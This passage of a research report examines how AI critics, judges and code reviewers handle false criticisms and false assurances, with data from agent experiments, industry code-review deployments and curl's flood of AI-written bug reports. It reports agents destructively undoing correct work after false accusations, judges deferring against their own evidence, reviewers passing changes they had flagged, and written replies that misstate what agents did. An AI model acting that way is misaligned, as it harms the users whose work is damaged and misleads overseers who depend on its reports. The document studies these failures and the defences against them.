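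For models like these, an overseer with limited time for extra checks should use it on assurances, because the models already examine most criticisms. The evidence covers single functions reviewed in isolation, mostly by models with extended reasoning turned off. Liu and Gao also wrote assurances that a careful reader could refute, and a real tool's mistaken assurances may be harder to spot.

### False accusations against finished work

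False criticisms did much more damage in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents that could change files and settings. Every scored run began with work known to be correct, which the agent had either just completed or taken over with records explaining it. The agent was then falsely told that the work had caused a later problem.

The workspace contained evidence supporting the work, but the facts that would refute the accusation were in an outside system the agent could not reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing facts. Mao and colleagues measured harm by replaying a fixed set of events, such as attempts to connect to a website, and calculating the share that failed.

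They ran 14 models on 365 tasks using Claude Code, a program that lets a model work on files. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%.

One task involved a setting that told a web server which certificate to use. A certificate lets browsers confirm a site's identity and set up an encrypted connection. Someone in charge of the infrastructure blamed the setting for a certificate mismatch and asked the agent to deal with it. The agent could see the setting and the record approving it. It could also see that there was no replacement certificate, so deleting the setting would stop all encrypted connections. Only the certificate provider's dashboard, which the agent could not open, showed whether the mismatch was real.

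GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged these constraints and deleted the setting anyway. In the replay, all 60 encrypted connections succeeded before the deletion and all 60 failed after it. Three other models kept the setting and asked the provider to check. Deleting the setting would leave the site without a working certificate whether or not the accusation was true, so the agent did not need to decide whether to believe the accusation to see that it should not act on it.

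Models often damaged work after finding the evidence that supported it. Claude Opus 5 did this in 11.5% of all its runs, which was more than half of the runs in which it did damage. Weaker models more often accepted the blame and then made the destructive change. Models' written responses were also an unreliable guide to their actions. Claude Opus 5 accepted the accusation, at least in part, in only 8.7% of runs, but it damaged the work more than twice as often.

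Agents were no better at defending work they had just completed and checked than work they had inherited with its records. They used evidence to defend their own work about seven percentage points less often. This is surprising because other experiments found that models judge their own code too favourably. A model that is lenient with its own work may still give way when someone criticises it.

Mao and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first was a written rule that the agent must present new, checkable evidence before undoing or deleting verified work. The second was a gate, a program that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed the request a second time. The third turned on the same gate only when the recent record suggested that the agent was accepting blame without evidence or ignoring the evidence it had.

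| Remedy | Runs in which the agent accepted blame | Runs that damaged correct work | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Written rule | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Gate always on | 23.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% | 8.9% |

The triggered gate cut average harm by 74%. But all the accusations were false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have scored perfectly. The experiment can't show how often these remedies would delay a needed repair.

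### Judges that hear a verdict in advance

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested models that were judging other agents' work. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed the work three times on its own, then again with a note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note identified no particular flaw or success.

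Brown and colleagues counted how often this reversed a correct verdict. Across all the tasks, their counts give rates from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38% for Claude Opus 4.7, with two open models in between. The next table combines the four judges' results and separates false criticisms from false assurances. Each percentage is a share of the work the judges had assessed correctly on their own.

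| Kind of work | Successful work failed after a false criticism | Failed work passed after a false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 61% | 34% |
| File tasks | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Software fixes | 21% | 36% |

False criticisms did more harm than false assurances on four of the five kinds of work, with software fixes the exception. Liu and Gao had found the opposite. Brown and colleagues suspect software fixes differed partly because the records of those tasks included tests that the software had passed, which made it harder to convince a judge that good work was bad. The judges may also have seen these well-known tasks during training.

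When the Claude judges reversed a correct verdict, they had usually checked the work and then deferred to the expert anyway. In one database task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a table. A judge confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed. Brown and colleagues had three models classify the harmful reversals by majority vote, and the models put 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals in this category. One of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges, so it classified some of its own mistakes. The Claude judges also reversed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps, so telling them to investigate harder might not help.

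An advance verdict can also correct a judge's mistake. In about a third of the corrections, the judge made a decisive check that it had skipped before. For example, one judge could not open a web page that an agent had cited, and assumed the agent's claim about it was plausible. After reading an advance verdict that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page and saw that the claim was false.

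Simple defences therefore also prevent some helpful reversals. Brown and colleagues added an instruction telling the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, not to defer to earlier verdicts. The share of its correct verdicts that it reversed fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of its incorrect verdicts that it reversed also fell, from 30% to 12%. If the advance verdict always contradicts the judge, the instruction improves accuracy only when the judge is right more than about 58% of the time on its own. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, the instruction raises final accuracy from 69% to 74%, still slightly below the 75% it would achieve without any advance verdict.

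### How often criticism makes answers worse

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) measured the effect of a critic that tried to help but didn't know the right answer. The critic read a model's reasoning and objected where the conclusion did not seem to follow, and the model then revised its answer. The models tested were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One set of questions consisted of school mathematics problems with a wrong hint added. In 5,996 trials, criticism led models to change 120 right answers to wrong ones and 95 wrong answers to right ones. Models changed only 2.1% of their right answers and corrected 29% of their wrong ones, but only 5.5% of their answers were wrong to begin with. At those rates, criticism raises accuracy only if more than about 7% of the initial answers are wrong.

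The tone of the criticism mattered too. Gentle critiques turned 88 right answers wrong and 49 wrong answers right, while firm critiques turned 32 wrong and 46 right. Some gentle critiques drew attention back to the wrong hint. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated how far a house's cost exceeded a budget, then invented an extra fee to match the hint. These counts are uncertain because they conflict with another table in the same paper. The net gain from firm critiques is 14 right answers by these counts, but about 124 by the accuracy figures.

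Criticism had much larger effects on questions about whether evidence showed that one thing had caused another. Under the most demanding form of criticism, models abandoned 21% to 32% of their right answers. Accuracy still rose by eight points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from only 33%) and by ten for Llama 3.3 70B (from only 41%). It fell by two points for GPT-4o (from 52%), though a change that small could be chance.

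These results also depend on which model marks the answers. Chang and Geng scored the same responses with two models, GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2. With GPT-4o as the marker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 17% of its right answers and criticism produced a net gain of 30. With GPT-5.2, it abandoned 33% and criticism produced a net loss of 11.

### Why models resist some false criticisms and act on others

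The false claims in these experiments differed in how easily a model could refute them. Each of Liu and Gao's false alarms concerned a particular operation, so a model could refute it by finding one existing check. The false criticisms in Brown and colleagues' tests were verdicts that the work was incomplete, so a judge could refute one only by confirming that the work met every requirement. To refute a false claim of success, the judge needed to find only one unmet requirement. In both studies, models were better at resisting claims that one piece of evidence could refute. The agents in Mao and colleagues' tasks had no way to refute the accusation.

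None of these researchers tested this explanation directly, and it cannot account for all the results. Liu and Gao's false assurances cited particular lines, so a model could have refuted many of them by checking a single line, but it often failed to check.

Agents may follow a false claim even when they have the tools to test it. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) kept tasks from six benchmarks unchanged but added plausible suggestions from a user that pointed to the wrong cause or the wrong fix. On command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 67.9% to 61.7%. Warning the agents about misleading suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

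Wrong suggestions of this kind resemble a criticism that is right about the symptom but wrong about the cause. Jin and Chen found that such criticisms were common when GPT-4o rejected buggy code. An overseer who asks an agent to fix the problem may therefore get a worse result by passing on the whole criticism than by passing on only the symptom.

The apparent source of a claim also matters. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a list of possible errors and asked which ones appeared in a failed piece of work. They then added a claim that the work contained all of them. The model accepted 80% of the errors it had not already marked when the claim was attributed to a human expert, 54% when it was attributed to an automated checker and 38% when it was attributed to another AI judge. Mao and colleagues likewise found that accusations from someone in authority led to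 more harm than any other kind of pressure they tested. When the accusation was part of the project's own files, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in about 40% of runs. Liu and Gao's false alarms came from an automated tool, and models might have resisted them less if a senior engineer had made the same claims.

The consequences also depend on what the model does next. Liu and Gao's auditors only returned a verdict, which an overseer could review before changing the code, but Mao and colleagues' agents could delete a working setting as soon as they received the complaint. When the gate was always on, agents still accepted blame in 23% of runs but damaged work in only 12%. An overseer can therefore investigate an unproven criticism but require evidence before an agent does anything hard to undo.

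## AI code review in daily use

Investigating a criticism takes time, and developers who keep receiving wrong ones may stop reading them. Companies that run AI reviewers on all their code therefore have to decide which criticisms to show. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made that choice for a reviewer it trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer checks every proposed change to OpenAI's own code and, by October 2025, was also checking more than 100,000 outside changes a day.

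### What a comment is worth

Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. They argue that developers bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and a reviewer that nobody uses catches nothing. They want its comments to maximise this quantity:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would cost 60 minutes if it got through, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes a further 15. If the comment has a probability p of being right, its value in minutes is

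60p − 5 − 15(1 − p) = 75p − 20

A comment saves time on average only if p, the probability that it is right, is more than 20/75, or about 27%. A comment that is 50% likely to be right saves an average of 17.5 minutes, while one that is 20% likely to be right wastes an average of 5 minutes.

The threshold falls as bugs waste more time. If a bug would waste ten hours, a comment is worth making when it has just over a 3% chance of being right. But if fixing a style issue would save only three minutes, the comment loses time even when it is certainly correct, because checking it takes five. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

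Only 21% of the flags from the harsh reviewer in the first section were right. With the costs above, those flags are not worth reading, even though the reviewer's approvals are strong evidence. The formula leaves out what people learn when a reviewer flags nothing, so a company that follows it will tend to get something closer to the lenient reviewer.

Developers can shift this balance by instructing OpenAI's reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, to share as many findings as possible, or to do something in between. As with CriticGPT's bonus for longer critiques, an overseer needs to know the setting to judge what it means when a review reports no problems.

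*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, describes a similar choice. The company's first attempt gave a model the changed lines and asked for bugs. This produced vague suggestions and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's engineers then wrote lists of what not to flag, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The new system averaged 1.2 findings per review over 131,246 reviews, a rate Cloudflare calls deliberately low.

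Developers may not want an AI reviewer even if it finds bugs in a test. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer built from small open models. It found the planted bugs in all 15 pieces of code it was tested on, though the bugs were easy. Experts who read its reviews of ten pieces of real Ericsson code made 10 negative comments about the reviews, 8 neutral and 6 positive. The prompt had asked for a critical review containing only things to improve, which left the model little room to say that code was fine. Nine developers then used the tool for 15 days, and four said it saved them time. Complaints from the nine were that reviews merely explained the code, concentrated on irrelevant areas or got facts wrong. Current models are far stronger, but a precise reviewer still needs the option of raising no issues.

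### Repository access and running code

Most early AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the code around them. This is fast, but they can't tell whether a change breaks something elsewhere. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved it further.

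Telling an AI reviewer to report more or fewer problems only trades missed flaws for false alarms, whereas giving it access to the repository reduced both. In signal detection theory, this means that access raises the reviewer's sensitivity, while the instructions only move its criterion. Access reduces false alarms because almost half of those that Zeng and colleagues examined came from ignoring the surrounding code, and a reviewer that can open the other files can rule out many such complaints before making them. If it can also run the program, it can test a suspected flaw and give the developer an input that triggers it.

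The repository doesn't contain everything a reviewer needs. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, points out that the reviewer doesn't know the developer's specific intentions and often lacks the full environment the program will run in. The reviewer therefore has to guess whether surprising behaviour is a bug or intentional.

### Reviewers for training and reviewers for people

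Developers also use automated reviewers to score programs while training a model to write code. Trębacz and colleagues say oversensitivity is acceptable in this setting because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more than avoiding false alarms. A false alarm takes up nobody's time and only withholds reward from one good program among many, but a missed bug gets rewarded, which teaches the model to write more bugs like it.

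An AI reviewer used in training can have extra information about the task, so it can enforce the instructions exactly. In everyday work, specifications are incomplete and conventions change. If the reviewer is as strict there as in training, it will report many violations of requirements that nobody set.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single reviewer used for both training and review could fail at both. A model trained too hard against an oversensitive reviewer may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which makes later review harder. Oversensitivity therefore does harm in training too, especially if the false alarms are consistent. Random ones roughly cancel out over many programs, but a reviewer that always flags the same harmless habit will train the model out of it.

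### What a code change after a comment proves

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. More than 80% of people's reactions to comments were positive.

A code change is better evidence that a review comment was valid than a thumbs-up is, because it takes more effort. It shows that someone thought the comment worth acting on. But the code's author may make a harmless edit because that is quicker than working out whether the comment is right. Authors at OpenAI also often used Codex to make the changes, so the same model may have written the code, criticised it and revised it. The agents tested by Mao and colleagues damaged correct work after false accusations, so an AI's willingness to revise its code is poor evidence that a criticism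 was valid.

Even if the bug is real, the edit may not fix it. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying an edit, closing the discussion and repairing the problem. It cites a deployment at Beko in which 73.8% of automated comments were resolved. This rate is well above OpenAI's figures, but it isn't comparable to them if people can resolve a comment without changing any code.

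A comment may also be correct even if it didn't lead to a code change. Trębacz describes dismissing comments as mistaken and discovering only after an hour of investigation that Codex was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also had trouble judging comments on code they didn't maintain. Some developers may accept that a bug is real but leave it for later. The reviewer's precision could therefore be higher or lower than 46%.

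The gap between 46% and 53% is uncertain in the same way. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on AI-written code, or people may take less care over code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues take the figures as a sign that the reviewer is about equally effective on AI-written and human-written code.

The figure for Anthropic's own reviewer is even more favourable. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). The true share of incorrect findings could be higher, because engineers can ignore a finding they think is wrong instead of marking it.

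None of these figures measures missed flaws. OpenAI's reviewer made no comment on 64% of the changes that Codex wrote, and its deployment figures don't show how many of those uncommented changes contained bugs. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, which is more relevant evidence, but they don't say how many fewer.

### A clean review read as a guarantee

In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer proposed a one-line change to a service that looked routine. The AI reviewer warned that the change would break authentication, the service's check on who is using it. The engineer fixed the problem and later said they would not have caught it alone. Anthropic describes the failure as easy to read past but obvious once someone points it out. If the reviewer had missed it, the engineer would have received a clean review with nothing to check.

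Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety instead of one layer of defence. In the talk, Trębacz says OpenAI has started to see people rely on the reviewer for verification, and some may assume a thumbs-up means the code is safe to deploy. OpenAI monitors how often problems get past review and did not consider this a prominent issue at the time.

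A developer who finds that an AI reviewer's comments are nearly always right may also start to trust the code it doesn't comment on, although precision doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers' top problem with AI review was that it had not caught all the important issues, ahead of comments that were too long or too numerous.

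An AI reviewer can also approve a code change that its own review criticizes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, a model named a specific concern about how the code worked and passed the change anyway. In another 106, it passed the change without raising any concern. Haiku accepted 28 wrong changes at its high effort setting, and 16 of those reviews named the actual defect. An overseer who read only the verdicts would have missed these criticisms.

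Clean reviews of AI-written code deserve particular caution when the reviewer had a small token budget. Trębacz and colleagues varied their reviewer's token budget and measured how many known bugs it found. Even with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs, and a bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But it consistently found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank.

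The test probably overstates how many bugs the reviewer finds in ordinary use. The known bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the test excluded any bugs that reviewer missed. A similar model may well miss them too.

The same underlying model also writes and reviews Codex's code, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots, and training could teach the model to write code that gets past its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in AI-written and human-written changes. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy. If the rate on AI-written code fell, the code might have improved, or its bugs might have become harder for the reviewer to detect.

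People are also less likely than before to catch what an AI reviewer misses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* measured how many comments human reviewers made per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes written with AI and to 46% for other changes. These figures do not show that clean AI reviews caused the decline, since people also had more code to read.

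### Dismissed warnings at Tencent

Some companies use language models to judge criticisms from older tools called static analysers, which warn about every line that might fail. Most of these warnings are false alarms. At Tencent, a Chinese technology company, developers inspect each warning, and a second person rechecks any they dismiss. Each inspection takes about 10 minutes. Dismissing a warning amounts to endorsing the code, so Tencent's second check applies to endorsements.

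In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could separate real bugs from false alarms. They collected 433 warnings about Tencent's advertising software, of which 105 concerned real bugs and 328 were false alarms. With a basic prompt, Claude Opus 4 upheld 83% of the real warnings but dismissed only 26% of the false ones. When it upheld a warning, the odds that the bug was real therefore rose by a factor of only 1.1.

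The best method, LLM4PFA, combined a model with further program analysis. The analysis worked out which conditions had to hold for the program to reach the suspected error, and the model checked whether they could all hold at once. The method dismissed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs, depending on the model.

At those rates, Claude Opus 4 would leave people about 112 warnings to inspect, of which 92 would be real. It would dismiss the other 321, of which 13 (4%) would be real, saving between 53 and 107 hours of inspection. The model would therefore keep about 88% of the 105 real bugs, but Du, Feng and colleagues say firms expect such a filter to keep at least 90%. They suggest that models replace only one of the two rounds of human inspection for this reason.

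The models' explanations also sped up the remaining work. Du, Feng and colleagues report that reviewers needed about 3 minutes to check a warning with an explanation and 10 minutes without one. In OpenAI's formula, with the same costs as before for a missed bug and a false alarm, this would lower the threshold for a worthwhile warning from 33% to 24%. An AI reviewer with better evidence can therefore report suspicions that would otherwise waste people's time.

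### AI approvals that replace human review

When Anthropic launched its AI code reviewer in March 2026, it said that the system would not approve changes and that approval was "still a human call". By October, the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was allowing some changes without human approval. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that an unresolved AI finding blocks a change, while a separate classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need human approval.

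Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more changes. The team also relied on tests, gradual releases and quick ways to reverse mistakes, so the figures don't measure how much the AI's approval contributed.

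The largest body of data comes from *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), which describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. A statistical model first estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident, and a language model then reads the code of those below a chosen level of risk. It can approve a change only if every part fits a safe category, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

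RADAR therefore acts on criticisms much more readily than on endorsements. This makes sense because a false alarm only leads to a human review that the change would have needed anyway, whereas a false endorsement can let a bug into the product. For many automated sources of code, approval also requires a clean record over the previous 60 days, so it doesn't depend on the language model's opinion alone.

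Changes that RADAR reviewed were undone a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But Meta chose them because they were low-risk. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged changes, even before any AI had read the code. The reported rates also cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, not only those it merged without a person. Adams and colleagues say their results are not a causal estimate. The results show that a company can approve routine changes this way on a large scale without an obvious rise in incidents.

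PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, has since adopted a system modelled on RADAR for changes by its own maintainers, as InfoQ reported in *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) gives a closer comparison from Vercel, a company that sells an AI reviewing agent. Vercel's classifier sorts changes by risk and approves the low-risk ones. None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review had to be undone, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. The difference is too small to be meaningful, and developers could choose whether to ask for a review. The approval also means less than it appears to, because the classifier judges how much damage a change could do, not whether the code is correct.

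*AI is approving our pull requests*, by the customer-service software company Intercom, describes a pilot in which AI approved just over 100 code changes and none were reversed. A pilot of that size could easily miss a true reversal rate of 2% or 3%. Intercom also reports that AI-written code was reversed about a tenth as often as human-written code, but that compares code by author, so it can't show whether an AI or a person should approve changes.

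Human approvals can be weak endorsements too. Before the experiment at Vercel, people approved more than half of all changes without commenting, and 18% in under five minutes. During the experiment, the classifier rated a change to how the site redirected visitors as high-risk and sent it to a person, who approved it. The change then caused an incident.

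## What false alarms do to the people who receive them

People worked with imperfect alarms in cockpits and control rooms long before they worked with AI reviewers. An alarm that sounds is a criticism, and one that stays silent is a weak endorsement. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call the tendency to act when an alarm sounds "compliance" and the tendency not to act while it is silent "reliance". This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the one in the first section.

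In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make an alarm less believable without making silence less believable. Missed problems should reduce only reliance. A developer tired of an AI reviewer's wrong comments would then trust its comments less but its clean reviews as much as before.

### An experiment with two bad alarms

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this by giving 32 students two jobs at once. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a key if the reading on a gauge left a safe range. Checking the reading took some mental arithmetic. Each student did 80 half-minute trials, and the gauge left the safe range in half of them.

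One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures, but also on 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never gave a false alarm, but it missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

The two bad alarms are each right on 48 of the 80 trials, but they make opposite kinds of error. The third group's alarm never misses a failure, so silence rules one out, but it sounds falsely so often that hearing it multiplies the odds of a failure by only 1.25. The fourth group's alarm never sounds falsely, so a failure is certain when it sounds, but it misses so many failures that silence divides the odds of one by only 1.25.

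| Group | Ability to detect failures (d′) | Average response time | Response time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect alarm | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Alarm with false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Alarm with misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

The false alarms did more harm than the misses. Students who heard them detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students with no alarm. They also followed the target less well while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge even though the alarm never missed a failure. The false alarms therefore reduced both reliance and compliance. Misses reduced only reliance, since students in the fourth group responded as quickly when the alarm sounded as students with a perfect alarm.

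Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately but may overlook a miss, so false alarms damage their general trust in the system more. The number of interruptions may matter too, because the third group heard 72 alarms and the fourth heard 8. The experiment was small, with about eight students in each group. Some other alarm experiments have found that misses weaken compliance as well.

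Students who heard many false alarms still responded to 93% of the true ones, compared with 96% for students with a perfect alarm. This does not fit a simple "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to true alarms. But the students who heard many false alarms took four times as long to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first. Most of their errors came from believing false alarms, which they did 35% of the time. An overseer in the same position would keep reading criticisms, but would spend more time on each and still accept some of the wrong ones.

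### How false reports ended curl's bug bounty

The maintainers of curl received false alarms for years. Curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars and televisions. In 2019 the project began a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the results on a blog.

False alarms were common from the start. In its first five and a half years, curl's bug bounty received 477 reports, of which 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described neither. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* still called the bounty a success, because the team could dismiss most bad reports within minutes, although long, well-written ones took more time.

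AI made false vulnerability reports easy to produce. By July 2025, only about 5% of the reports curl had received that year had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total, and some team members had only about three hours a week for curl. At a 5% success rate, the team would spend 30 to 240 person-hours for every real vulnerability, compared with 10 to 80 at the earlier rate of 15%.

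Some reports even contained false evidence. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that blamed a function that did not exist and included a record of a debugging session that never happened. Even a convincing crash transcript is evidence only if the overseer can reproduce the crash.

Refusing all AI-assisted reports would have been a mistake, though it might have seemed reasonable in May 2025. Stenberg wrote that month that curl had not received a single valid report made with AI help, in a post that Willison quotes in *4 posts tagged “daniel-stenberg”*. By December, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to announce. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 13 December 2025 that two of that week's six reports were still clearly AI slop.

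Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that payments would stop on 31 January. The bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000. Stenberg hoped that ending it would remove the incentive to submit invented flaws. Curl may have been an extreme case, because HackerOne, which ran the reporting platform, saw no comparable rise at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails.

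### Accurate reports that still overwhelmed the team

Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes how slop had stopped being a problem when curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, without a bounty. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities rose back to about 15% or 16%, and almost all reports showed signs of AI assistance. An informal poll found the same trend at dozens of other projects, so the end of the bounty can't be the whole explanation, and better models probably contributed.

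Some AI-assisted work was very useful. Engineers at Aisle, a security company, used AI tools to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits both the tools and the skilled people who backed up the findings.

But accurate reports also take time to check, and there were more of them. By May 2026, curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July (*curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва*, 2026). Anyone who found a vulnerability that month had to wait until August to report it. The maintainers shut out true and false reports alike, whereas the cry-wolf story would predict that they learn to ignore individual reports.

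For a stretch in October, curl received about ten reports a day. It responded by asking people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hoped that outsiders would help assess these vulnerabilities, and accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit them.

### Other bounties at the end of 2026

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund run through HackerOne that rewards people who find flaws in widely used free software, paused new submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne (2026) said that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between the number of flaws people were finding and open-source projects' capacity to fix them. It did not blame false reports. The fund paid only for flaws that maintainers had already confirmed and fixed, so the maintainers would have filtered out most false reports first.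 HackerOne gave no date for reopening. The Node.js project lost its bounty as a result, but Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says the project still accepts reports.

Other organisations were still receiving mostly false reports. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). Google suspended its bounty for open-source software on 1 October, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, and expects to give an update in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

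Two organisations could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about AI-written reports in the same month. In October 2026, Stenberg described the reports sent to curl as typically accurate (*ignore the slop*, 2026). Google was still offering between $100 and $31,337 for a valid report when it suspended its programme, while curl was offering nothing. Google's payments may have attracted more careless reports, but the two organisations also differ in many other ways.

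### Eighty agents and a flaw that did not exist

If a sender has more AI agents review reports first to filter out false ones, the filtering can fail badly, as Agarwal (2026) describes in *Refute-or-Promote*. Agarwal spent 31 days using AI agents to look for defects in seven targets, including OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt internet traffic.

The agents reported that OpenSSL was vulnerable to an attack on encrypted messages. The sender encrypts the message with a one-time key, then adds filler bytes called padding to the key and encrypts that too. An attacker who intercepts the message can repeatedly alter the encrypted key and submit each version to the recipient's software. If the software fails differently depending on whether the padding is valid, each failure reveals a little about the original key.

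More than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, and Agarwal writes that they unanimously endorsed this finding. In the more detailed account, ten dedicated reviewers all confirmed it. Some of the agents were told to refute it.

A separate agent that had not seen the earlier discussion then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. In the two cases with a wrong key, OpenSSL returned identical values, so an attacker would have seen no difference. The other agents had assumed that valid padding meant the software had recovered the real key, which is true of the original message. But when an altered message happens to have valid padding, the software recovers a wrong key, and decryption fails just as it does with invalid padding.

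The ten reviewers shared an assumption, so their agreement was little better evidence than one reviewer's opinion. An OpenSSL maintainer who received the report with ten endorsements would still have had to run the test.

Agarwal then made testing mandatory before reporting a security flaw. Across the project, the agents rejected about 79% of some 171 suspected flaws, mostly by argument, before anyone reported them to maintainers. The remaining reports led to four officially registered vulnerabilities. One person ran the project and refined the method along the way, so the results don't show how much each step helped.

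The agents also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Agarwal had another agent look for a smaller trigger, and it found one of 4.8 kilobytes. Tests can be wrong too. One seemed to expose a leak in another encryption library but had only detected its own calculation.

### Reports that arrive with a working test case

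Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tried using models such as GPT-4 to look for vulnerabilities in its code, but they raised too many false alarms. Its newer system lets a model build and run test cases, and discards any suspected bug that the model can't reproduce. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used this system to find 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single version of Firefox. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. It has not published a false alarm rate.

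Mozilla also spends less time deciding how serious each bug is. If a test case triggers certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla assumes an attacker could exploit the bug and rates it high severity, usually without building an attack to check.

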